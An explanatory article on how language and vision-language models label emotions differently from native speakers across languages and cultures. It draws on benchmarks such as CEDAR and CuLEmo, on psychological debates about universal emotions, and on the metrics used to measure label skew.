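# Cross-lingual and cross-cultural bias in the emotion labels assigned by language and vision-language models

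## What does it mean for a model to favour an emotion label in one language?

A model favours an emotion label in one language when it gives that label more often than native speakers of the language do for the same items. "Favour" refers only to this difference in frequency and implies no feeling or intention. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can name the emotion in a message, a story or a described event, and vision-language models can do the same for a picture. Researchers call this task automatic emotion recognition. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists uses that range from public-health research on loneliness to tracking what customers think of a product.

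*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a test in seven languages built from everyday situations likely to evoke different emotions in speakers of different languages. In one scene, relatives meet in a living room after months apart, and the close female family members greet each other with cheek-to-cheek kisses. Asked how they would feel while exchanging the kisses, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers settled on happiness, while Chinese and Japanese speakers settled on embarrassment.

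A model's preference for an emotion label shows only in its totals across many scenes. If it answers "happiness" to one scene in all five languages and is right in three, the two errors prove very little, since a model can miss a single scene for many reasons. CEDAR has 1,166 text-only scenes per language, and embarrassment was the majority answer to 326 of them in Japanese, 166 in English and 143 in Swahili. A model that answered "embarrassment" 150 times in each language would look well balanced in English and Swahili, but in Japanese it would use the label less than half as often as people do, even though it used it equally often in every language.

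Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CuLEmo*, asked people in six countries how they would feel after not tipping a waiter. The majority answer was guilt in the United States, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, and neutral in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same question, telling it each time which country it lived in, it answered "guilt" for all six.

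### From a scene to a score

The test is multiple choice. Each item is a question about a short scene or a picture, and the pictures may come with some background. Researchers give the model a prompt containing the item, an instruction and a closed list of emotion labels. CEDAR's English instruction is to "select ONE emotion that best matches the situation" from a list of fourteen words. Dai and colleagues wrote the whole prompt, including the list, in each of the seven languages. They also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that it returns its most likely answer.

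Native speakers (annotators) read the same item and choose from the same list, and their majority choice becomes the gold label, the answer counted as correct. Dai and colleagues collected at least five votes per item in each language and added two more annotators when the first five produced no majority. Each language community votes separately, so one scene can have several gold labels, one per community (culture-level labels). Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. Prevalence is the share of items whose gold label is a given emotion. The prevalence of embarrassment is 28% in CEDAR's Japanese text scenes and 12% in the Swahili ones.

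A majority vote discards the labels that fewer annotators chose. In CuLEmo, three votes out of five decide the label and the other two are discarded, which Belay and colleagues list among their study's limitations. CEDAR has 8,162 text items across seven languages, and 6,477 of them had a minority label that Dai and colleagues counted as valid. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ArtECulture*, collected labels for 2,783 artworks from English, Chinese and Arabic speakers and kept only the 1,864 on which each group reached a majority. Mohammad warns that a majority label may leave out the perceptions of whole groups.

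The annotators' vote can also distort a label's measured prevalence. If two annotators in five chose amusement for every scene in a test, amusement would never win the vote, and its measured prevalence would be zero. A model that answered "amusement" even occasionally would then seem to overuse the word.

CEDAR and CuLEmo are single-label tasks, whereas multi-label tasks let people and models choose several emotions per item. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) collected multi-label annotations for texts in 28 languages. Annotators rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and an emotion counted as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average rating exceeded 0.5. If two of five annotators rate an emotion 1 and 2 and the rest rate it 0, the average is 0.6, so the emotion counts even though a majority vote would exclude it. Two ratings of 1 would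 average only 0.4, which is too low.

*MultiEmo-Bench* (Chen, Furusawa and colleagues, 2026) kept the full spread of votes. Twenty annotators per picture ticked any of eight emotions they felt, and the leading emotion got more than ten votes in only 47% of the 10,344 pictures. The pictures came from two older data sets, whose annotators had each seen a single candidate emotion and accepted or rejected it. The new leading emotion matched the old label just 48% of the time. The researchers chose about half of the pictures because at least one AI model disagreed with the old label, so the match rate is probably higher across the older data sets as a whole.

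When each item gets exactly one label, a model that overuses "surprise" must underuse some other emotion. But if items can have several labels, a model can overuse every emotion at once by assigning more labels per item than people do.

### Whose emotion?

"The emotion in a text" can mean at least four things, and studies often mix them.

A model's labels can be compared with what the writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social-media users labelled 729 of their own posts, and then other people and five models labelled the same posts. Both the people and the models agreed poorly with the writers, with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models found more of the writers' emotions than human readers of the same age group, gender and race did (50% against 29% on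 average), but 38% of the guesses were right in both cases. This suggests that the models chose more emotions per post.

Most text data sets record the emotion that readers perceive rather than the one the writer felt. Muhammad and colleagues define this perceived emotion as "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt". *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents*, a 2022 paper on Japanese posts labelled by their writers and by three readers each, found that writers' and readers' labels differed most for anger. In some sentences, readers missed the writer's anger. Even a model that matched Japanese readers perfectly could therefore name anger less often than Japanese writers feel it.

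A label can also name the emotion that a text or picture evokes. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, give the example of the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", which the journalist may have written without feeling but which Italian and French readers will take very differently. They had annotators rate some 10,000 English sentences from both the writer's and the reader's point of view. The reader ratings were further from neutral, so changing the question can change the mix of labels even when the sentences stay the same. Work on pictures usually concerns evoked emotion. One image in ArtECulture, of a solitary figure watching the moon, evokes sadness in Chinese viewers, who see loneliness, and contentment in English and Arabic viewers. The emotion of a figure in the picture is a separate matter, which Chen, Furusawa and colleagues told their annotators to ignore.

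The kissing and tipping questions are about what a person in a described situation would feel. The scene has no author whose feelings could be recovered, so the annotator has to imagine being there. It may also contain several people with different feelings. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) reports that a model that predicted an emotion for each person in a text strongly outperformed models that labelled the text as a whole. Questions in the same test can also be about different people. One CEDAR picture comes with a question about how the teacher at the desk feels, and another with a question about how "you" feel. Annotators may well apply different norms to a stranger than to themselves.

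### The list of labels and the valence-arousal plane

Many label lists go back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people everywhere share a few basic emotions and show them in similar facial expressions. The usual six are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Mohammad considers many tenets of the theory discredited or in question, but still sees a case for using its categories, because people talk about their feelings in these words. Researchers also use longer lists. CEDAR adds awe, contentment, relief and embarrassment, among others, and Li and colleagues used 27 emotions plus "neutral".

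Whether people can choose "neutral" matters a great deal. CuLEmo offers five emotions and "neutral", and neutral was the majority answer to 87% of its 400 questions in Germany and to about half in the United States. CEDAR has no neutral option, so somebody who would feel nothing in particular must still pick an emotion. This may partly explain why contentment is, on average, its most common gold label. Translation adds another difficulty. Belay and colleagues point out that Amharic has no exact word for surprise.

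Psychologists also describe emotions by position instead of by name. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Drawn as two axes, as in the circumplex model that James Russell published in 1980, they divide a plane into four quarters. Dai and colleagues sort their fourteen labels like this:

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | anger, disgust, fear, pain | amusement, happiness, surprise |
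| Low arousal | embarrassment, sadness | awe, contentment, desire, relief, sympathy |

The plane shows how far apart two answers are. A model that answers "happiness" where people chose contentment gets the pleasantness right but overestimates the arousal. If people chose embarrassment, as Japanese speakers did for the cheek kisses, the same answer is wrong on both axes.

Some of the placements are debatable. Surprise can be pleasant or horrible, and evidence from EmoBank suggests it has no settled place on the plane. Buechel and Hahn tried to predict how strongly headlines expressed each of Ekman's six emotions from the headlines' ratings for valence, arousal and a third axis, dominance (how much in control a person feels). Their predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.78 for joy but only 0.17 for surprise, though people did not agree much about surprise either (0.36). Any finding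 that models lean towards pleasant, excited emotions therefore depends partly on where the researchers put surprise.

### Language, country and culture

So far "Japanese speakers" has stood for a culture, a shortcut that most studies take. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who share a language but not the same beliefs or clinical norms. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on culture in LLMs and found that none explicitly defined culture. Of these, 37 used region as a proxy for it, 35 used language and 17 used both together.

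Studies use language as a stand-in for culture mostly because every text has a language, whereas information about the writer's country, religion or class is often missing. But this makes results harder to compare than they look. The "Arabic" labels in ArtECulture come from native speakers of Arabic, 74% of whom live in Egypt, while those in CuLEmo come from people in the United Arab Emirates. The two tests could therefore give different results for how a model treats Arabic speakers, and both could be correct.

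The same ambiguity applies to the model. Researchers can independently change the language of the instruction, the language of the scene or the country named in the prompt. The claim "The model favours surprise in Arabic" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these was Arabic.

### Three findings that go by the name of bias

Papers in this field use "bias" for at least three different results.

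One form of bias is lower accuracy in some languages. All 16 models that Chen, Song and colleagues tested were most accurate on the English labels. The most accurate overall, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched 59% of the English labels, 51% of the Chinese and 40% of the Arabic.

A model can also produce a skewed mix of labels, giving some more often than they occur and others less often. Researchers usually express this as the ratio of how often the model gives a label to how often that label occurs. Dai and colleagues found that Aya-Vision-8B, a small multilingual model, heavily overused "surprise" for Arabic scenes with pictures, but not in the other languages.

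A model's accuracy does not show how skewed its labels are. A model that answered "neutral" to every German question in CuLEmo would be 87% accurate without ever naming an emotion. On a test with equal numbers of happiness and embarrassment scenes, a model that always swapped the two labels would have zero accuracy, even though it used each label as often as it should.

The remaining sense is stereotyped attribution, where a model assigns an emotion because of the nationality or group in the prompt, whatever the scene contains. Adilazuarda and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers had models converse as people of a stated religion, region or caste, among other traits. Both teams found significant stereotyping and warned against chatbots with such personas. With emotion labels, a model that stereotypes would, for example, answer "embarrassment" to scenes that Japanese annotators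 labelled "relief", because the prompt says the person is Japanese. GPT-4's six identical answers about tipping show the opposite fault, because the answers should have varied by country. A stereotype would also skew the label totals, so counting labels is not enough to detect one. Researchers have to keep the scene the same and change only the nationality.

The discussion below focuses mainly on the skewed mix of labels. An accuracy score shows how often a model is wrong, but not which emotions it reports to users too often and which it rarely reports.

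## How far do people from different cultures disagree about which emotion fits?

People from different cultures agree fairly well about faces and much less about situations. *Effect of observer's cultural background and masking condition of target face* reports that 20–30% of judgements differed when Western and East Asian observers labelled the same faces. In CuLEmo, the test with the tipping question, the majority answers of any two countries matched on only 29% to 55% of the 400 questions. But Belay and colleagues had looked for situations that evoke different emotions in different countries, so agreement about everyday events is probably higher. Germans also chose "neutral" so often that their agreement with another country depends mostly on how often people there chose it too.

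### Ekman's case for universal emotions

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard separately found that people in Western and Eastern countries mostly chose the same emotion words for the same photographed expressions. Those people might have learned the expressions from the same films and magazines, so Ekman and Wallace Friesen turned to people in New Guinea who had seen very little outside media. In their 1971 study, they told each person a short story, showed three faces and asked which face fitted. People largely chose the faces that Ekman and Friesen expected. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reprints the stories. One describes a person looking at something that smells bad, but another names the emotion, describing a person whose child has died and who "feels very sad".

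In *Facial Expression and Emotion*, Ekman (1993) set his critics a demanding test, writing that nobody had found a picture in which at least 70% of one cultural group saw one basic emotion, such as fear, while a similar share of another group saw a different one, such as anger.

Ekman's theory allows more cultural variation than its critics sometimes suggest. In a 1969 paper, Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen wrote that cultures may differ in what evokes an emotion and in the rules for showing it. The universalist view therefore predicts that Japanese and American annotators will give photographs of faces roughly the same mix of labels, but it doesn't predict that they will agree on which emotion fits a situation, such as a kiss on the cheek or a waiter getting no tip. It also doesn't predict agreement on every label in a long list. Ekman found that amusement, relief and pride share a single type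 of smile, so annotators can't tell them apart from a smiling face alone.

### Barrett's reply

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known critic of this view, argues that people construct emotions from concepts they learn through language and culture. On her account, Ekman's stories and word lists gave participants the concepts whose universality he was testing.

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Gendron, Roberson, Barrett and colleagues compared how Himba herders in remote villages in Namibia and visitors to a science museum in Boston sorted 36 photographs of six posed expressions into piles by feeling. Half of the participants first heard six words in their own language (anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happy and neutral), and the rest heard none.

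Without the list, the Americans separated smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed up the sad and disgusted ones. The Himba grouped smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but not scowling, pouting or nose-wrinkling ones. They also tended to name their piles after actions, such as laughing or looking at something, while the Americans used emotion words. After hearing the list, the Americans made piles that matched all six expected categories, but the Himba piles still matched only two, smiling and wide-eyed faces.

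This is good evidence that the word list accounts for some of the results in Ekman's experiments. It is weaker evidence that the Himba cannot recognise anger in a face, since people may sort by action just because it feels natural to them. Gendron and colleagues also mention an earlier study of other Himba villages, which concluded that Himba and British people recognise each other's emotions from wordless sounds. Ekman conceded that his experiments show what a face can signal but not what people usually take from it.

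The tests described so far give annotators a closed list of emotions, as Ekman did. If Barrett is right, the list makes answers from different cultures more alike, and gold labels understate how differently people would describe the same scene in their own words. Similarly, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, say that in research on faces, fixed lists tend to inflate accuracy, while free naming brings out more cultural variation.

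### People read their own group better

Most of the evidence lies between these two positions. A meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, found that people everywhere recognised emotions more often than chance, but did better with people from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same country. Members of majority groups were also worse at recognising the emotions of minority members than the reverse.

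The psychology magazine In-Mind, which gives the number of articles in the meta-analysis as 87, compares the effect to dialects, with everyone speaking the same language of expression in a local accent. Another possible explanation is that people are prejudiced when they judge outsiders. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004), in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, tested the dialect idea by building whole faces from only the left or right half of a photograph. Participants from the United States, India and Japan showed a larger in-group advantage for the left-half faces. Prejudice against a group should affect both versions equally, so at least part of the advantage must come from the expressions.

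The same pattern holds for voices. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2021) pooled 37 studies and found that listeners recognized emotions less accurately as the cultural distance between them and the speaker grew.

The in-group advantage predicts that annotators will make more errors when they judge people from other cultures, but not that a culture will favour any particular label. A set of gold labels therefore depends on who is in the pictures as well as on who labels them.

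### Fear, surprise and the East Asian observers

Rachael Jack and colleagues at the University of Glasgow found that Western and East Asian observers judged specific emotions differently. In *Cultural Confusions Show that Facial Expressions Are Not Universal* (2009), they tracked the eye movements of 13 Western and 13 East Asian observers viewing photographs of seven expressions. According to a summary by Yan, Young and Andrews (2017), the Westerners looked at the eyes and mouth, while the East Asians looked mainly at the eyes. The East Asian observers confused fear with surprise and disgust with anger, and a computer program that used the same information made the same mistakes.

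*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* describes a 2012 follow-up by Jack and colleagues. They showed 15 European and 15 Chinese participants moving faces that contracted different combinations of muscles, and worked out which movements each group associated with each emotion. The Europeans associated each of the six basic emotions with its own set of movements, while the Chinese participants' sets partly overlapped.

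Discover's *Emotions are Still Universal* disputes the conclusion, pointing out that the East Asian observers in the 2009 study scored 58%, where guessing would have given 14%. Emotion Researcher's *Understanding the Face as a Dynamic Communication Tool* answers that beating chance is too weak a test. With six options, groups that get 20% and 90% right both beat the 16.7% expected from guessing, so both would count as evidence of universality.

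When counting labels, the size of the gap between groups matters more than whether both beat chance. Jack's samples were tiny, but the newer comparison of Western and East Asian observers also found that faces Westerners saw as fearful tended to look surprised to East Asians. East Asian gold labels should therefore contain more surprise and less fear than Western ones for the same pictures of faces. A model that used "surprise" equally often for both groups would then be using it at the wrong rate for at least one of them.

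Larger studies have moved away from the six basic emotions. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues, including Alan Cowen of the company Hume AI, asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from 4,659 natural photographs and to rate each expression, in their own language, on 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network trained to predict these ratings identified 28 distinct dimensions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* collected 45,231 recorded reactions to 2,185 videos and found 21 kinds of emotional experience in both the English-language and the Japanese reports. The people who labelled the recorded faces were all in the United States, so the study is weaker evidence of how Japanese viewers would read them.

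Even if two cultures share all 21 kinds of experience, they may have them at very different rates. Comparing label counts across languages requires shared categories, but the counts may still differ.

### What people show, want to feel and feel towards others

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why those rates might differ, and each implies a different pattern of labels.

Display rules are a culture's norms about who may show which emotion, to whom and when. Ekman and Friesen introduced the idea and David Matsumoto developed it. People in collectivist societies, which put the group before the individual, are thought to avoid showing negative emotions to preserve social harmony. Gallant and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students covered their feelings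 with smiles, while the Americans kept the same expressions as before.

If this holds generally, texts and photographs from Japan should get fewer anger and disgust labels than American ones. But display rules govern what people show, so they alone give no reason to expect a difference in answers about how "you" would feel. Display rules also don't always change facial expressions. Athletes from different cultures at the 2004 Olympics reacted to victory and defeat with similar expressions. Collectivism is also a poor guide to how much emotion people express. In one survey, Latin Americans, whom researchers usually class as collectivist, expressed emotions more strongly overall than European Americans.

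Ideal affect, a concept from the psychologist Jeanne Tsai, is the way people would like to feel. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research as showing that Western cultures favour excited states and East Asian cultures favour calm ones. On CEDAR's list of fourteen emotions, English speakers should therefore choose happiness and amusement more often, and Chinese and Japanese speakers should choose contentment and relief more often. This prediction requires the further, plausible assumption that the feelings people value also influence the feelings they report or imagine. The theory also predicts little about unpleasant scenes, where the choice is between labels such as anger and embarrassment.

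Shinobu Kitayama distinguishes socially engaging emotions, such as friendliness, shame and guilt, which tie a person to others, from disengaging emotions, such as pride, anger and frustration, which assert the person's independence. People from cultures that value interdependence should therefore choose labels for engaging emotions more often, while people from individualist cultures should choose anger and pride more often.

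CEDAR's counts only partly fit this theory. Embarrassment, a close relative of shame, was the winning label for about twice as many text scenes in Japanese as in English, as the theory would suggest. But it was even rarer in Swahili than in English, and East African societies usually count as collectivist too. Guilt is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, cite work by Kitayama, Tsai and others for the view that individualist societies emphasise personal guilt, while collectivist ones use shame to hold the group together. On that view, guilt should be more common in individualist countries, even though it is an engaging emotion. Belay and colleagues told CuLEmo's annotators to count shame as guilt, so that dataset cannot settle the matter.

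### Emotion words do not translate one to one

All these comparisons assume that annotators in different languages choose from the same list, which De Bruyne (2023) disputes in *The Paradox of Multilingual Emotion Detection*. Some emotion words, such as the Czech *lítost* (a torment brought on by suddenly seeing one's own misery), have no counterpart in other languages. Others, such as Russian *gnev* and English "anger", are dictionary equivalents but differ in meaning.

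Some languages lack a word for a basic emotion. Tahitian has none for sadness, and Amharic has no exact word for surprise. Ekman replied that people without a word for an emotion may still have it, noting that the anthropologist who reported the Tahitian case had seen sad faces on people who had suffered a loss. Barrett holds that people need the concept of an emotion to have it, though De Bruyne leaves open whether they need a word to have the concept. Ekman proposed asking Tahitians to pick out the face of someone whose child had died, but as of 1993 nobody had run that test with speakers of any language said to lack a word for an emotion.

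The dispute matters less for label counts than it seems. If two peoples feel exactly the same but one language's word for "happy" also covers relief, annotators in that language will choose it more often. Such mismatches are common. *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of English and Arabic emotion words in which only one pair, "happiness" and *farah*, passed the tests for equivalence. Languages also have some common ground. De Bruyne points to a 2019 analysis of emotion words in 2,474 languages by Jackson and colleagues, whose title reports "both cultural variation and universal structure".

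Whole sentences can also lose their emotion in translation. In May 2022, Qian and colleagues used Google Translate to translate about 5,500 emotional posts on the Chinese platform Weibo from Chinese to English, and two qualified translators marked every error that affected the emotion. About half of the translations contained such an error, and 42% contained a major or critical one. (Belay and colleagues mistakenly cite this result as English to Chinese.) One gamer's boast of being too good to have rivals became "I just have no friends".

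Slang, negation, abbreviations and words with several meanings caused many of these errors, which have little to do with emotion concepts, and newer systems may well handle them better. Translation preserved the emotion best in joyful posts. When researchers translate a data set and keep the original labels, labels for anger or fear are therefore more likely than labels for joy to end up on sentences that no longer express those emotions.

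### Disagreement within one culture

A gap between two cultures is hard to interpret without knowing how much people disagree within each. Gendron and colleagues measured how consistently participants grouped faces with the same expression. The Himba averaged 50% and the Americans 67%, so the 17-point gap between them was about half the Americans' 33-point shortfall from perfect consistency. The many valid minority labels in CEDAR also suggest that people within a culture often disagree.

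People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments. One of Qian's translators marked the same 100 posts twice, two months apart. On whether a translation had damaged the emotion, kappa was 0.90 between that translator's two rounds and 0.67 between the two translators. On how serious the damage was, kappa was lower, at 0.76 between the two rounds and 0.37 between the two translators.

When people within each country disagree about which emotion fits, small annotation panels can make the countries look different even if they aren't. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people would choose happiness for a scene and 40% would choose embarrassment. The majority label from a panel of five would be embarrassment about 32% of the time, so the gold labels from the two countries' panels would differ on 43% of scenes like this. If 90% of people in both countries chose happiness, the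 labels would differ on fewer than 2%.

Ekman required 70% agreement within each group, which prevents much of this noise, but CuLEmo assigns a gold label when as few as three of five annotators agree. Some of the mismatches between its countries must therefore be noise. One could estimate how many by splitting a single country's annotators into two panels and counting how often their majority labels differ.

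Noise of this sort matters less for totals, because it largely cancels out over many scenes. CEDAR's gap in embarrassment between Japanese and Swahili (28% against 12%) is about ten times the standard error expected for a test of that size. Personal habits do not cancel out in the same way. If a few easily embarrassed people labelled most of the Japanese scenes, the total would reflect their habits more than those of people in Japan generally.

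## How is a skew measured against how often each label is correct?

The usual measure of a skew is the ratio of a model's count for a label to the gold count, but this ratio is easy to misread. The most detailed published figures come from CEDAR, the test with the cheek-kissing scene. On CEDAR's pictures, a model with no preference for any label would seem to overuse "surprise" and "disgust" and to avoid "contentment".

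### What CEDAR contains

CEDAR has 10,962 items, made up of the same 1,566 scenes in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Of these scenes, 400 have a picture and 1,166 are text only. Because the versions are translations of one another, any difference in gold labels between two languages must come from the annotators or the translation.

Dai and colleagues based most scenes on statements about customs or moral choices from existing collections, such as Cultural Atlas, an educational site from which they drew entries on 75 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 turned each statement into a short story with a question about how a character feels. Meta's Llama 3.3 then rewrote the text-only stories to address the reader as "you" and deleted phrases that revealed the emotion, such as "sparking a mix of excitement". People checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found that 93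 kept their meaning and no longer named an emotion. The researchers then kept only scenes to which language models had given different answers in different languages, so CEDAR is not a representative sample of daily life.

For the picture items, students searched Google and Baidu for an image, and an image generator made one when they found none. The accompanying text leaves out whatever the picture shows. GPT-4.5 translated everything from English. Native speakers checked the translations and rated a sample of 100 at an average of 9.16 out of 10 for keeping the facts of the scene.

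To test the gold labels, Dai and colleagues had two more native speakers per language label 70 picture items and 100 text items. Agreement with the gold labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 for text and from 0.69 to 0.77 for pictures. The counts of gold labels are therefore somewhat less dependable for pictures. The researchers then ran 17 models on the text items and 15 of those models on the pictures.

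### The prediction ratio

For an emotion e, the prediction ratio is

ρ(e) = N(predicted = e) / N(gold = e)

where N counts items. Dai and colleagues call it emotion prediction propensity. They calculate it globally, over all languages together, and separately for each language. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a global ratio of 3.00 for amusement on the picture items, which means that it answered "amusement" three times as often as the annotators' majority did.

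Meteorologists have long used the same formula, which they call "frequency bias". JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide for weather forecasters, gives the invented example of a year in which rain was forecast on 120 days and fell on 105. The frequency bias is 120/105, or 1.14, so rain was forecast slightly too often. The guide warns that this number compares only relative frequencies, not how well the forecasts match the weather. In the example, 38 of the 120 rain forecasts were wrong, even though the frequency bias is close to 1.

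Two other quantities do measure the match. Recall is the share of items with gold label e on which the model answered e. Precision is the share of the model's e answers that were right. Both have the number of correct e answers on top, so that number cancels when one divides recall by precision:

recall / precision = (correct / gold) / (correct / predicted) = predicted / gold = ρ(e)

In the rain example, recall is 82/105 (0.78) and precision is 82/120 (0.68), and dividing recall by precision gives 1.14 again. On a plot of recall against precision, all labels with the same ratio lie on a straight line through the origin. The Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR describes a diagram for forecasters, published by Roebber in 2009, that uses this relationship.

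A ratio of 1 therefore means only that recall equals precision, and both can be zero. Suppose a model labels 100 scenes as follows:

| Gold label | Model: happiness | Model: embarrassment | Model: surprise | Total gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happiness | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| embarrassment | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| surprise | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total answers** | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The ratio for surprise is 10/10, or 1, although all ten "surprise" answers are wrong and the model missed every surprising scene. Embarrassment has a ratio of 0.5, but the model was right every time it gave that answer. Happiness has a ratio of 1.4, with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.57.

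Psychologists who study how people read faces have the same difficulty, since someone who calls every face happy will label all the happy ones correctly. *Shades of smiles* distinguishes presentation bias, which comes from showing some emotions more often than others, from response bias, which comes from people choosing some labels more often than others. Psychologists often correct for both with Wagner's unbiased hit rate, which is recall multiplied by precision. They square the number of correct answers for an emotion, then divide by the number of times the emotion was shown multiplied by the number of times people chose its label. In *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization on adults' recognition*, which tested South Asian and White participants, the rate was 0.86 for happy faces and 0.20 for fearful ones.

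In the table of 100 scenes, the unbiased hit rate is 0.46 for happiness, 0.50 for embarrassment and 0 for surprise. The 0 shows that every "surprise" answer was wrong, which the ratio does not show. But an overused label and an underused one get the same unbiased hit rate if the recall of each equals the precision of the other. To show both the direction of a skew and the quality of the answers, researchers need to report both the ratio and the unbiased hit rate.

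### What would a model with no preferences score?

A model that makes many mistakes will overuse rare labels even if it has no preferences, because a rare label is wrong for far more scenes than it is right for. A ratio of 2 for a rare label therefore doesn't by itself show that the model prefers that label.

Dai and colleagues do not calculate how large this effect is, but one can work it out from their published counts. Suppose a model recognises the right answer on a share a of the items, whatever the emotion, and on the rest picks evenly among K labels. Let p be the prevalence of emotion e, and let the test have N items. The model recognises e in a·p·N items. It has to guess on (1 − a)·N items and answers e on one in K of those. Adding the two and dividing by the p·N items whose gold label is e gives the no-preference baseline:

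baseline ratio = a + (1 − a) / (K·p)

If all labels were equally common, p would be 1/K and the baseline would be 1. The baseline is above 1 for labels rarer than 1/K and below 1 for more common labels. With CEDAR's 14 labels, 1/K is 7.1%, or about 29 of the 400 picture items. Nine labels are rarer than that on average, and five are more common.

A reasonable value for a is 0.3. The model would then get another 5% of items right by luck, for an accuracy of 35%, about the average of the 15 models on the pictures. The table compares the baseline with the global ratios that Dai and colleagues published for these models.

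| Label | Average gold count (of 400) | No-preference baseline | Published range | Models above baseline (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contentment | 111.9 | 0.48 | 0.29–0.77 | 10 |
| happiness | 63.4 | 0.62 | 1.05–2.46 | 15 |
| embarrassment | 39.7 | 0.80 | 0.20–0.98 | 2 |
| relief | 39.4 | 0.81 | 0.46–2.19 | 7 |
| awe | 34.6 | 0.88 | 0.34–1.26 | 3 |
| fear | 20.4 | 1.28 | 0.62–2.05 | 6 |
| amusement | 17.7 | 1.43 | 0.67–3.82 | 12 |
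| sadness | 16.4 | 1.52 | 0.63–2.17 | 3 |
| surprise | 12.9 | 1.85 | 1.40–5.16 | 9 |
| desire | 11.9 | 1.98 | 0.43–2.11 | 1 |
| sympathy | 9.7 | 2.36 | 0.56–2.48 | 1 |
| pain | 8.9 | 2.55 | 0.15–1.62 | 0 |
| anger | 8.3 | 2.71 | 1.00–2.75 | 2 |
| disgust | 4.9 | 4.38 | 0.65–1.73 | 0 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that models labelling pictures favour surprise and amusement and under-predict contentment and embarrassment. The baseline supports this for amusement and embarrassment. Twelve of the 15 models use "amusement" more than an even guesser would, and 13 use "embarrassment" less.

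The evidence that models generally favor "surprise" is weaker. Six of the 15 models answer "surprise" less often than they would by guessing evenly among the labels, even though all 15 have a ratio of at least 1.40. The ratios of two small models, Aya-Vision-8B (5.16) and MiniCPM-V-4.5 (4.74), are too far above the baseline for guessing to explain.

The result for contentment changes most when models are compared with an even guesser, which picks every label equally often. Every model's ratio to the human count is well below 1 for contentment, yet ten of the 15 choose it more often than an even guesser would. Contentment is the gold label for more than a quarter of the pictures, so any model that often guesses will fall short of the human count. Happiness is also a common label, so an even guesser would choose it too rarely, but every model overuses it. This makes happiness the clearest preference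 in the table, although a ratio like Gemma 3's 1.05 would look unremarkable by itself.

Disgust and pain show the opposite pattern. Half of the ratios for disgust are between 0.80 and 1.28, close to the ideal of 1. But a model that guessed evenly would answer "disgust" about 21 times in 400 pictures, while the tested models gave that answer between three and nine times. When they mislabel a scene, they rarely answer "disgust". This is not necessarily a fault, because disgust is rare in CEDAR, and a model that guessed each label in proportion to its prevalence would have a ratio of 1 for every label.

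The right comparison therefore depends on the question. A ratio of 1.8 for surprise means the model assigns that label too often, whatever the cause, which matters to anyone who receives the labels. But it is no evidence that the model has a particular tendency towards surprise.

The baseline is rough. It assumes that a model recognises every emotion equally well, which is surely false. It also uses one accuracy for all models, but this makes little difference. With each model's own accuracy, the baseline for surprise ranges only from about 1.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.96 for MiniCPM-V-4.5. Some models do not officially support all seven languages, so the average counts do not fit them exactly.

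### Labels with only a few items

Surprise is the gold label for only six of the 400 Arabic picture items, so each extra "surprise" answer raises a model's Arabic ratio for that label by 0.17. According to EUMeTrain's lesson for forecasters, *Frequency Bias (B or FBI)*, the ratio becomes "large and unstable" when an event is rare. Some labels are even rarer, with disgust the gold label for two Japanese pictures and pain for three of the 1,166 Japanese text scenes.

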